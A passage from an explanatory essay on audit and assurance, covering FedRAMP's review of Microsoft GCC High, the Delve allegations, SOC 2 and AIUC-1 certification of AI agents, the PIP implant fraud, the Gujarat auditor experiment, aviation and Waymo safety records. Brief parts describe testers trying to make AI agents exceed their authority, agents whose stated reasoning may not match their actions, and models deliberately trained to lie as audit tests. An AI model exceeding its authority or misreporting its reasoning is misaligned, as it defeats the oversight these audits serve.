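If that is right, the missing documents were a common-cause error. They weakened the assessors' review before FedRAMP's staff saw the evidence, and the Justice Department may have lacked them too. The assessors shared their doubts with FedRAMP through a confidential channel it had set up for concerns assessors would not put in their official reports, so an agency that relied on an official report would not have learned of those doubts.

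FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions. At a meeting that December, John Bergin of Microsoft argued that FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department. He later told ProPublica that if FedRAMP was unhappy with an assessor it had approved, it should have taken the matter up with the assessor. That is a fair point about managing assessors, but FedRAMP could not catch earlier reviewers' mistakes if it had to accept their findings.

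In 2024 a second FedRAMP team examined two of the many services in GCC High and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, largely because so many agencies already used it. The Justice Department's approval had encouraged agencies to adopt it during the review. FedRAMP attached a warning about unknown risks and told agencies to study the evidence carefully.

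The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the programme's job is to give agencies enough information to judge risk, and that it does not determine whether a service is secure enough. Agencies often lack the staff to make that decision, so they rely on the assessors.

Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted, and that GCC High meets federal requirements. Kratos stands by its assessment, says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams, and denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. The reporting gives good evidence that FedRAMP's reviewers could not judge the product's security, but it does not show that the product is insecure.

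The problem extended beyond Microsoft. GAO found around 2020 that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor, and ProPublica reports that FedRAMP had authorised many services despite missing details. For company accounts, the Journal of Accountancy reports that 2025 inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, found significantly fewer auditors with too little evidence for their opinions than in 2024. That count covers all kinds of evidence, so it does not show how often auditors rely too heavily on suppliers' reports.

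### Accusations of ready-made reports

The GCC High reviewers knew that they lacked evidence, but a false report can mislead a reader who has no such warning. In March 2026, an anonymous group accused the start-up Delve of making this possible. Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that uses AI agents to collect evidence and draft reports for SOC 2 and other standards. It promised to finish in days a process that normally takes weeks or months, and told Inc. in January that it had more than 1,000 customers.

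DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused Delve of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without proper checks. The group said that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were almost identical, down to the grammatical errors, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Delve denied fabricating reports, and its chief executive called the allegations misleading, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files*. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified the claims but thought them specific enough to take seriously.

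Similar wording is weak evidence by itself. All SOC 2 auditors use the same criteria, and many small software companies run on the same cloud hosts with similar controls. The allegation that draft reports already contained the auditor's conclusions is more serious, because an auditor cannot know the result of a test before running it.

Whether or not the accusations are true, they point to a weakness in the advice to read reports carefully. A customer who reads one supplier's report in full cannot tell that hundreds of other suppliers have the same one. Discovering this requires comparing reports across suppliers, and a customer has neither the access nor much reason to do so. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications could still face liability and regulatory trouble.

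### A supplier that changes without notice

A type 2 report covers a past period, and customers who use it assume that the supplier still works in much the same way. This is usually reasonable for a data centre, because the locks, guards and backup routines it had in September will probably still be in place in December.

Model providers often let customers choose between a fixed version of an AI model and a name that always leads to the newest one. Suppose the wholesaler's software supplier uses the name, and on 10 November the provider replaces the model with one that is better on average but worse at recognising credit notes. The software supplier has changed none of its own code or controls, so its managers can honestly sign the bridge letter. The model provider's security report is also still accurate, but nobody has tested the system that now reads the wholesaler's invoices.

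The supplier can reduce this risk by using a fixed version of the model and by asking for a contract term that requires notice of changes, although providers eventually retire old versions. It can also keep a set of invoices with known answers, including many credit notes, and run them through every new version before customers use it. An auditor can check that the supplier does this without understanding how the model works. Asking the provider to let someone inspect the model is less likely to work because, according to the Journal of Accountancy, AI developers rarely let outsiders check their software.

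The wholesaler can protect itself better by restoring the check that lapsed when the clerk left. If staff compare payments with orders and delivery records, they will catch many misreadings, whichever company's system caused them. The wholesaler's auditor can test this check directly and rely less on the other three reports. The check works because staff can compare each invoice with an independent record. A company that uses an AI model to summarise legal contracts has no such record to compare the summaries with unless someone reads the contracts.

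In October 2026 the AICPA published draft SOC 2 criteria that cover monitoring of AI models, training data, attempts to manipulate a model through its prompts, and the risks of automated decisions. Umesh reports that if the AICPA adopts them, they will apply to examinations that begin on or after 31 December 2027. In November it also proposed new criteria for the supplier's description of its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The description would be more useful to readers if it had to name the models a supplier uses and explain who may change them.

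### SOC 2 combined with AIUC-1

Companies do not have to wait until 2027 for tests of the AI itself. As Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports, the AICPA announced a joint service in October 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents. It pairs a SOC 2 examination of a supplier with certification of the supplier's AI agents under AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. (ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, certifies how a company manages AI.)

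For AIUC-1, outside auditors collect evidence about the controls on an agent, and AIUC tests the agent's behaviour and issues the certificate. AIUC's July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The owner should limit the agent's payment tools and the amount it can pay, and record every use of the tools. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority or reach restricted data. AIUC prefers such records to the agent's account of its reasoning, which may not match what it did.

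AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. If the wholesaler's model provider replaced the model at a random moment, the next test would come about six and a half weeks later on average, compared with six months for an annual test. The program could still pay a lot of invoices in that time. In its response, AIUC recommends that banks and other financial firms reassess an AI system whenever a change could affect its risks, such as a new model version, new instructions or wider permissions. A firm can do this only if it finds out about the change. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

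A large number of tests can provide less assurance than it seems to. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. If the tests were spread evenly, each category would have about 417. By the rule of three, an agent that passed them all could still fail up to about 0.7% of the time in any one category. This limit applies only to situations like those in the tests.

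AIUC-1 also has some of the same weaknesses as SOC 2. According to Zeltser, the standard does not define an AI agent, so the supplier decides which of its systems to certify and with which tools and data. The supplier also chooses the auditor. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm, Schellman, was the first auditor AIUC accredited for the standard, and it sells the kind of independent assurance that Desai recommends. AIUC says that a supplier's certificate does not show that a particular customer has set up the system safely.

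Independence is harder to establish. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. Its founders answer that the insurance gives it a reason to be honest, because AIUC loses money if certified agents cause losses. This is a better incentive than most auditors have, but it applies only to harm the policies cover, and large claims may arrive years after AIUC has collected its fees.

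AIUC acknowledges that relying on a few assessors or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". For example, a failure that AIUC's own tests miss could go unnoticed in every agent it certifies. Auditors are beginning to use such agents too. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, has had one of its AI systems certified and is joining the group that helps shape the standard. If the wholesaler's software supplier and auditor both used certified agents, both certificates would depend on AIUC's tests.

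## Audit as ritual, and tests of whether auditors tell the truth

A purchasing department that files a supplier's SOC 2 report unread can still show that it asked for an audit if the supplier later leaks customers' data. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), has built a theory around this kind of benefit. He argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that politicians and the public expect more from audits than auditors can deliver, and that audits multiply anyway.

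### Power's argument

Power was writing mainly about Britain, where governments had given public bodies more freedom to run themselves but still wanted central control. Audit seemed to offer both, because ministers could leave managers alone and send in auditors afterwards.

An auditor who can count a university's money cannot easily tell whether it teaches well, because people disagree about what good teaching is and its effects may take decades to appear. So auditors check the university's system for checking itself. They ask whether it surveys its students, whether a committee reads the results, and whether the minutes record the committee's decisions. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors do much the same when they confirm that an AI company has a procedure for testing its models.

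A university that expects such an audit introduces the survey, sets up the committee and keeps the minutes so that the auditors have something to examine. Power calls this making an organisation auditable. The next audit can then go smoothly even if teaching has not improved.

Power calls audits rituals because, in his account, a clean report reassures everyone involved regardless of what the auditors found or whether they could have found anything. The auditors earn fees that match the public's high expectations, and the regulators appear to be in control. Failures do little harm to auditing because people can rarely agree that an audit has failed. If a company collapses soon after a clean audit, its auditors can reply that the public misunderstood what an audit is for.

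In a 1994 article for The Independent, Power wrote that "often very demanding" audits are needed, because public bodies and businesses without strict outside oversight tend towards fraud and waste. But he objected that Britain had taken a narrow idea of audit too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability, including face-to-face ones.

### Decoupling and colonisation

Suppose inspectors judge a school by its written lesson plans. The head might ask a deputy to write plans for everybody, which the inspectors read and the teachers ignore. Power calls this decoupling, because the audit no longer affects the teaching. Or the teachers might spend their evenings writing the plans themselves, then stick to them even when a class is confused. Power calls this colonisation. The inspectors have now changed the teaching in ways that make it easier to inspect but no better.

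Colonisation is harder to detect, since the records are accurate and the staff really do what they have written down. Power found signs of it in value-for-money auditing, in which auditors examine whether public money is well spent. A case study of his research for the REF, the UK's assessment of university research, explains that these auditors promised to look at outcomes and whether policies worked, but tended to look at measurable outputs and costs. (The case study is itself an example of what Power describes. Universities write them because they now have to account for the effects of their research outside academia.)

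### What the certifier checked at PIP

Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received breast implants that the French company PIP made with industrial silicone, according to an estimate in Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*. PIP could sell the implants in Europe because TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body it had hired, had approved its design documents and quality system.

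According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder later told police that staff had hidden the evidence of the unapproved gel before the auditors came. TÜV was examining PIP's system for ensuring quality, as Power would expect, while PIP was filling implants with that gel. French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010.

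The auditors would not have needed to know any chemistry to become suspicious, but they would have needed to look at the manufacturer's invoices. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 implants a year and each takes 300 grams of gel, so it needs 30 tonnes a year. If its invoices for the year show only 10 tonnes from the approved supplier, most of the gel must have come from somewhere else.

Judges disagreed about whether TÜV should have investigated. The EU court held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but that a body with evidence that a device may not meet the requirements must take all the steps needed to find out. The court left compensation to national law. Four months later, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a patient's claim for €40,000, according to DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017).

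French judges took a stricter view. In February 2021, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held that TÜV should have noticed the "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP bought from its authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court awarded €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 plaintiffs. In May 2021, a Paris appeal court also found TÜV negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women. In 2023, the court in Aix awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

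DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants* reports TÜV's defence that it had never found any evidence of industrial silicone. This may well be true, but an auditor who announces every visit and does not check the invoices is unlikely to find any. The EU has since required notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their devices.

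### Objections to the thesis, and Power's replies

PIP fits Power's argument well, but a critic could reply that anyone can find one bad audit. Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, makes this complaint about Power's 1994 essay setting out the thesis. Power declined to define audit there because he held that the idea of audit matters more than what auditors do. Maltby objects that this lets him count almost anything as evidence, and gives the example of a Scottish school project in which children did a "health audit" of their snacks. Many of Power's examples would not count as audits under a stricter definition, such as an examination by someone other than the responsible party.

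The evidence for Power's "audit explosion" was also thin. Maltby cites a study of public management in eight countries by Hood and colleagues, who found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically and had even declined. They suspected Power of selecting on the dependent variable, which here means studying only places where auditing had exploded. Such a sample cannot show what caused the explosion or how common it is.

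Maltby also gives examples of audits with real content. In 1997 an audit that Nike had commissioned and paid for revealed serious dangers to workers at a factory in Vietnam. In the cotton town of Oldham in the mid-19th century, shareholders had one vote each and chose amateur auditors from among themselves. The shareholders relied heavily on the audited accounts, which local newspapers printed. The auditors had good reason to be accurate, because they worked for the people who used the accounts and were often among them. Larger investors later bought these shareholders out, and preferred financial controls and inside knowledge to audits.

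Maltby's least charitable suggestion is that academics, doctors and civil servants like the thesis because they resent being held accountable. That may explain some of its popularity, but it is irrelevant to whether auditors find what they are supposed to find.

Power began to reconsider the argument publicly in 2000, in an essay subtitled *Second Thoughts*. In 2003 he conceded that systematic evidence might be "most limited and problematic" where the thesis was most interesting. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he lists three weaknesses that critics had identified: the thesis focused on Britain, relied on selective cases, and offered no mechanism to explain why auditing persists when so many people complain about it.

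Power (2019) had proposed a mechanism a few years earlier, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*. It starts from the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an auditor trace a figure in a company's accounts back to the original receipt. Staff first turn their work into simple, standard records, such as entries on a checklist. Others then combine these into a report on the whole organisation, and sometimes into a ranking. The staff know that the records leave a lot out, but they fill them in every week and their managers discuss the totals, so people gradually come to treat the totals as the facts about how well they are doing. University staff who despise rankings still collect the data for them, and may be proud of a good result.

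The same process can also do good. Power observes that an organisation may sincerely hold a value but be unable to act on it until somebody keeps records. A hospital cannot manage the cost of treating a patient until its accountants have worked out how to calculate it. A restaurant that wants to avoid illegally caught fish needs a record of where each catch came from. Power now describes auditing as a trade-off, in which records can help an organisation act on its values but can also distort them.

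This version is more plausible than the original but harder to refute. If auditing can either undermine a value or strengthen it, a regulator needs to know which is happening in a particular case. To find out, someone would have to measure the thing being audited and compare the result with what the auditors reported.

### An experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists made this comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) studied a scheme that the state's High Court had introduced in 1996. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent the state regulator a report.

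The scheme had most of the safeguards an accreditor would want. Each audit team had four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified the team every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close a factory that did not file a report.

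Almost everybody involved thought the reports were worthless. Factories in the old system paid an average of about $480 for an audit, and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200. Measuring everything properly at a typical textile factory would have cost about $800, so many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator's staff reviewed the reports only as a formality because they did not believe them.

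The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in an experiment covering all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories for the new system and left the rest under the old one. They assigned each factory in the new system an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of $900 from a central fund, so the factory could neither choose its auditor nor stop the payment. Engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same place, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

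A 20% rate is enough to worry a dishonest auditor. If an auditor invents the readings at ten factories, and each has a one in five chance of a back-check, the chance of escaping all of them is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

A single back-check proves little, because a chimney that gives off 140 milligrams of dust per cubic metre one week may give off 170 the next. But honest differences of this kind should go in both directions. Under the old system, the auditors' readings were too low on average, by 0.30 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from one factory to another.)

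Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of factories met the 150-milligram limit for dust, but back-checks at the same factories showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had put most of their readings slightly below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
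| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the table suggests.

The improvement came from changing auditors' incentives, not from finding better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms were working under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory under the reformed system. These firms already knew how to measure dust but had lacked a reason to report it accurately, so their problem was different from the skills gap between an aviation regulator and a manufacturer.

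### Effects on pollution

The researchers surveyed the factories again about six months after the last audits. Factories under the reformed system were emitting 0.21 standard deviations less pollution on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research centre that supported the work, reports a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and it was clearer for water pollution than for air pollution. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

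This pattern fits how the regulator punished offenders. It kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so very dirty factories had much more to fear from an honest report than those slightly over the limit. The size of the average reduction is less certain, because several factories in the old system had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

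The experiment also cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every factory in the new system got the whole package, but it does offer some hints. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when the researchers began to pay for accuracy. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that one could happen there too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a factory can still bribe an auditor it did not choose, and if factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work.

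In 2015 Gujarat extended the scheme to the whole state, with software that assigns auditors at random. Factories pay a fixed price, according to J-PAL. The experiment gives good reason to expect this to help, but only if the state also keeps checking the auditors' readings. To measure dust, the state has since introduced devices in chimneys that send live readings to the regulator. Someone has to check that factories haven't tampered with the devices, but the regulator no longer depends on three visits a year.

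The results support Power's description of the old system but count against the idea that audits must work that way. For more than a decade, Gujarat had qualified auditors, official forms and annual reports, yet learned very little about its pollution. Better pay and a risk of exposure then turned many of the same auditors into a useful source of information within two years. The factories also reduced the pollution itself, rather than changing in the way Power calls colonisation, because the auditors were measuring the harm that the scheme was meant to prevent.

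### When there is no second measurement

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. One limit is that the reform relied on someone being able to repeat the auditors' measurements. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* explains that auditors and back-checkers used the same technology and standard procedures. If an auditor's readings were consistently lower than the back-checkers', the regulator had reason to doubt that auditor.

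Credit ratings are harder to check. A rating agency grades how likely a company is to repay its debts, which nobody can measure at the time of the grade, and the company that issues the debt often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Strobl and Xia could not say which rating of a particular company was right, but an agency's judgement of risk should not depend on how much it might earn from the client. A regulator could look for similar patterns among other auditors by having auditors paid by different parties examine the same things.

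Suppose an auditor reports that a company's AI model is honest with its users. No instrument measures honesty, but a second auditor could ask the model the same questions and compare the answers. This would catch an auditor who had invented the results, as many auditors did in Gujarat. But if the questions were poor, both auditors would get the same reassuring answers. Similarly, a second team that visited PIP by appointment and read the same documents would probably have approved the company too.

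A regulator can create a case in which it knows the answer, instead of measuring an unknown property again. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. For the AI model, the regulator might prepare 20 versions, train ten of them to lie about one subject, and ask the auditor to identify those ten. An auditor who finds nine has shown effort and some ability. The regulator still would not know how well the auditor finds kinds of dishonesty that nobody has thought to plant.

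A regulator can also look for a measurable trace of the property. PIP's gel purchases were a good trace because a company cannot fill an implant with gel it does not have. PIP could have forged the invoices, but it would have needed the supplier's help to make the two companies' records match. Traces of honesty in an AI model are much easier to produce without honesty. If the regulator counts how often a model admits to being unsure, the company can train it to say so more often, whether or not that makes it more honest, which would be colonisation in Power's sense.

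Sometimes people learn the truth by waiting. Defaults eventually show which credit ratings were too generous. DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021) reports that doctors had noticed unusually high rupture rates in women with PIP implants. They could notice this only because the implants were already in use and had begun to fail.

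## Safety learned from systems in service

The aviation industry has learned much of what it knows about safety by studying aircraft that failed in service. This helps to explain what Downer calls the aviation paradox. No test can show that a critical system will fail only once in a billion hours, and the calculations engineers use instead rest on assumptions that may be wrong. Yet airlines fly thousands of near-identical aircraft almost continuously for years, and these have proved about as reliable as the calculations predicted. Downer cites a 1998 estimate that someone who took a random airline flight every day would take 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash, which is a risk of about one in ten million per flight.

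### Why airliners turn out as reliable as predicted

Downer argues that regulators' confidence in a new aircraft really comes from the service record of earlier ones, although the paperwork suggests that it comes from tests and calculations. The FAA looks at how earlier aircraft have performed, judges that the changes in the new one will not make it worse, and assumes that it will be about as reliable. An insurer similarly judges a new customer from the claims of similar customers.

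This works only if the new aircraft is similar, and airliners change very slowly. Manufacturers have been refining the same basic design for almost 70 years. Composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's commands electronically, save weight and therefore fuel, but manufacturers waited until air forces had used them for decades before putting them in airliners.

A regulator can predict an aircraft's reliability from the record of similar ones, but to improve it, engineers have to find out why aircraft fail. After the loss of two de Havilland Comets in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that the rectangular windows had caused cracks at their corners. Pressure tests had missed the problem because they did not reproduce real flights closely enough. Airliners now have oval windows. Boeing collects such lessons in a volume that its engineers consult when planning a new aircraft.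 Many of these lessons are very specific, such as how metal weakens around a certain pattern of rivets, and become useless if the design changes.

After a panel came off a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, Downer explained in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* why engineers cannot replace experience from service with more analysis. To raise a system's reliability from 99.99% to 99.999%, they have to anticipate events that happen once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000. For each further nine, they must anticipate events ten times rarer, and eventually they miss something.

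Downer also doubts that regulators can enforce slow change by rule, because nobody can define exactly what counts as a light modification. The 737 MAX, for example, was legally a new version of an aircraft with a huge service record, but no earlier 737 flight could have revealed what MCAS would do with a faulty sensor.

### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, departed from the standard design with an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys, and a nose that moved so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights. One crashed, in July 2000. If the risk had been one in ten million per flight, the chance of any crash in 50,000 flights would have been about 0.5%. One crash is too few to estimate the rate accurately, but it is good evidence that Concorde was more dangerous than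 ordinary airliners. Its engines shared housings, which the rules forbid on other airliners and which contributed to the accident. The Soviet equivalent, the Tupolev Tu-144, made 55 passenger flights and crashed twice over its lifetime.

Nuclear reactors have the same difficulty on a larger scale. There were only about 400 commercial reactors in 2011. Downer calculates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be about a tenth of what is needed to demonstrate the reliability their regulator requires. Reactors also differ in how they work, and builders adapt each one to its site. After the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters, nuclear experts argued that the failure of those plants' designs was little evidence about the safety of other plants. Downer replies that, by the same reasoning, one design's accident-free years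 are not evidence that another design is safe.

A nuclear regulator therefore has to rely on tests and models, whereas the FAA only appears to rely on them. Estimates of the actual rate of serious meltdowns range from one per 1,300 reactor-years to one per 3,600, depending partly on whether Fukushima counts as one meltdown or three. These rates are far higher than official assessments predicted.

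Slayton and Spinardi reported in 2016 that many aviation engineers saw the move to composites as a radical innovation, which counts against Downer's account. Downer answers that this only shows how conservative the engineers are. That doesn't fully meet the objection, because if composites were a radical change and airliners stayed safe anyway, slow change may matter less than Downer thinks. Settling the question would require measuring how new a design is before its safety record is known. Concorde was obviously new, but most cases are harder to classify.

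### What the method needs

An industry can learn this way only if many near-identical units are in use, because otherwise rare failures will not appear often enough to study. People have to notice the failures, and those who know about them have to report them honestly, even when they are at fault. Society has to be able to bear the early losses. Designs also have to change slowly enough for lessons from one version to apply to the next.

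### How far a driverless car must drive

Driverless cars have the best service record of any system with learned parts. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how long such a record would have to be. Their benchmark was the US death rate on the roads in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car with that rate has a chance of (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ of driving n miles without a death. Setting this chance at 5% gives

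n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

The 3/n rule gives the same answer. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance. That is the minimum, because it assumes nobody dies. To measure a death rate of this size to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

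Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. This is close to the 275 million miles in the calculation, but it does not show that Waymo's cars kill no more often than human drivers do. The calculation assumes that no deaths occur in those miles and that the system in the car never changes. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage still too small.

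Injuries are common enough to compare. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo counted its own crashes using the reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It counted human drivers' crashes using police records from the same areas, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

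Waymo did this analysis itself, although outsiders can repeat it with public data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an institute funded by American insurers, covered about 50 million driverless miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that IIHS found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, but a higher rate than theirs in Austin. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. Both could be right, since IIHS counted a wider range of crashes and only included those through the end of 2024.

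Waymo's comparison covers city streets but not freeways, where its cars have driven too little for a comparison. None of its cities has much snow. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the figures do not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

The comparison also pools every version of the software. Waymo reports driving millions of miles a week. At five million miles a week, one version would need more than a year to cover 275 million miles, and an update would probably replace it before then. But over five million miles, average human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about three, so Waymo could see within a week or two if an update made its cars as dangerous as human drivers. The company might not find out for years if an update affected only the rarest and worst crashes.

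### Waymo's freeway ban and recalls

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). On 5 November three of its cars entered a construction closure on a Californian freeway, and the next day one tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from all the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo also stopped freeway trips everywhere else.

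Waymo then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a repair and kept the cars off freeways in the meantime.

None of these incidents affects the injury figures, which exclude freeways and count only crashes. Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers on ordinary streets and still be unreliable near roadworks. In one respect the system worked as it does in aviation, because the regulator acted on near misses before anyone was hurt. Waymo can also update every car quickly, although a faulty update can reach them all just as quickly. It filed a second recall in November, over cars that did not respond properly to police directing traffic, and Claims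 Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company had already finished the update for that recall.

A quick repair may also fail. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that all the affected cars had already received new software. Eleven months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most known incidents had happened after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The NTSB, the federal board that investigates air crashes, is also examining the incidents and intends to issue safety recommendations.

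The Comet investigators could explain why a rectangular window cracked, so engineers had good reason to expect an oval one to last. If a self-driving car mishandles school buses because of a fault in a learned component, developers can retrain that component on more examples of buses. But if they cannot explain the original mistake, they may not know whether the retraining worked until the cars have encountered many more buses.

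### How much of a record passes to the next AI model

AI companies change their products much faster than aircraft makers do. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026).

Frontier AI models meet the need for many identical units. If a model handles 100 million conversations on its first day, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would occur about 100 times that day. If nobody reports a failure, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below 3 in 100 million only if users would have recognised and reported every failure. If they recognise and report only one failure in 1,000, the clean record provides no more evidence than 100,000 carefully checked conversations, and the true rate could be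 as high as 3 in 100,000.

The company then releases another model. An aircraft engineer can list the parts that have changed and look up how the others have performed. Developers have no such list for a newly trained model, whose behaviour may differ in ways they did not intend. Suppose the old model failed dangerously once in a million conversations, and the company is 90% sure that the new one is as good. If the company is wrong, the new model fails once in 1,000. The risk in the next conversation is then

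0.9 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/10,000.

Nearly all of this comes from the 10% chance that the old record does not apply. Another year of good service from the old model would hardly change the answer, but better evidence that the two models behave alike would change it a lot.

There is some evidence that lessons from older models may not apply to newer ones. In the Transluce study of user identities, the latest Claude models mentioned the user in their reasoning much less often than Claude Opus 4.5 had. An auditor who had learned from the older model to look for such mentions would usually have missed the effect of the user's identity in the newer ones.

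Experience with the safeguards around a model carries over better to new models. A cap on payments or a log of the model's actions works the same way whichever model is running. Developers can also keep a file of past failures, like Boeing's volume of lessons, and test every new model on them. Cautious customers can wait for others to use a model first, as airliner manufacturers did with fly-by-wire. A hospital might wait until other industries had used a model for a year, but it would learn little about how the model handles prescriptions if they had only used it to draft emails.

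### Failures that come too late to learn from

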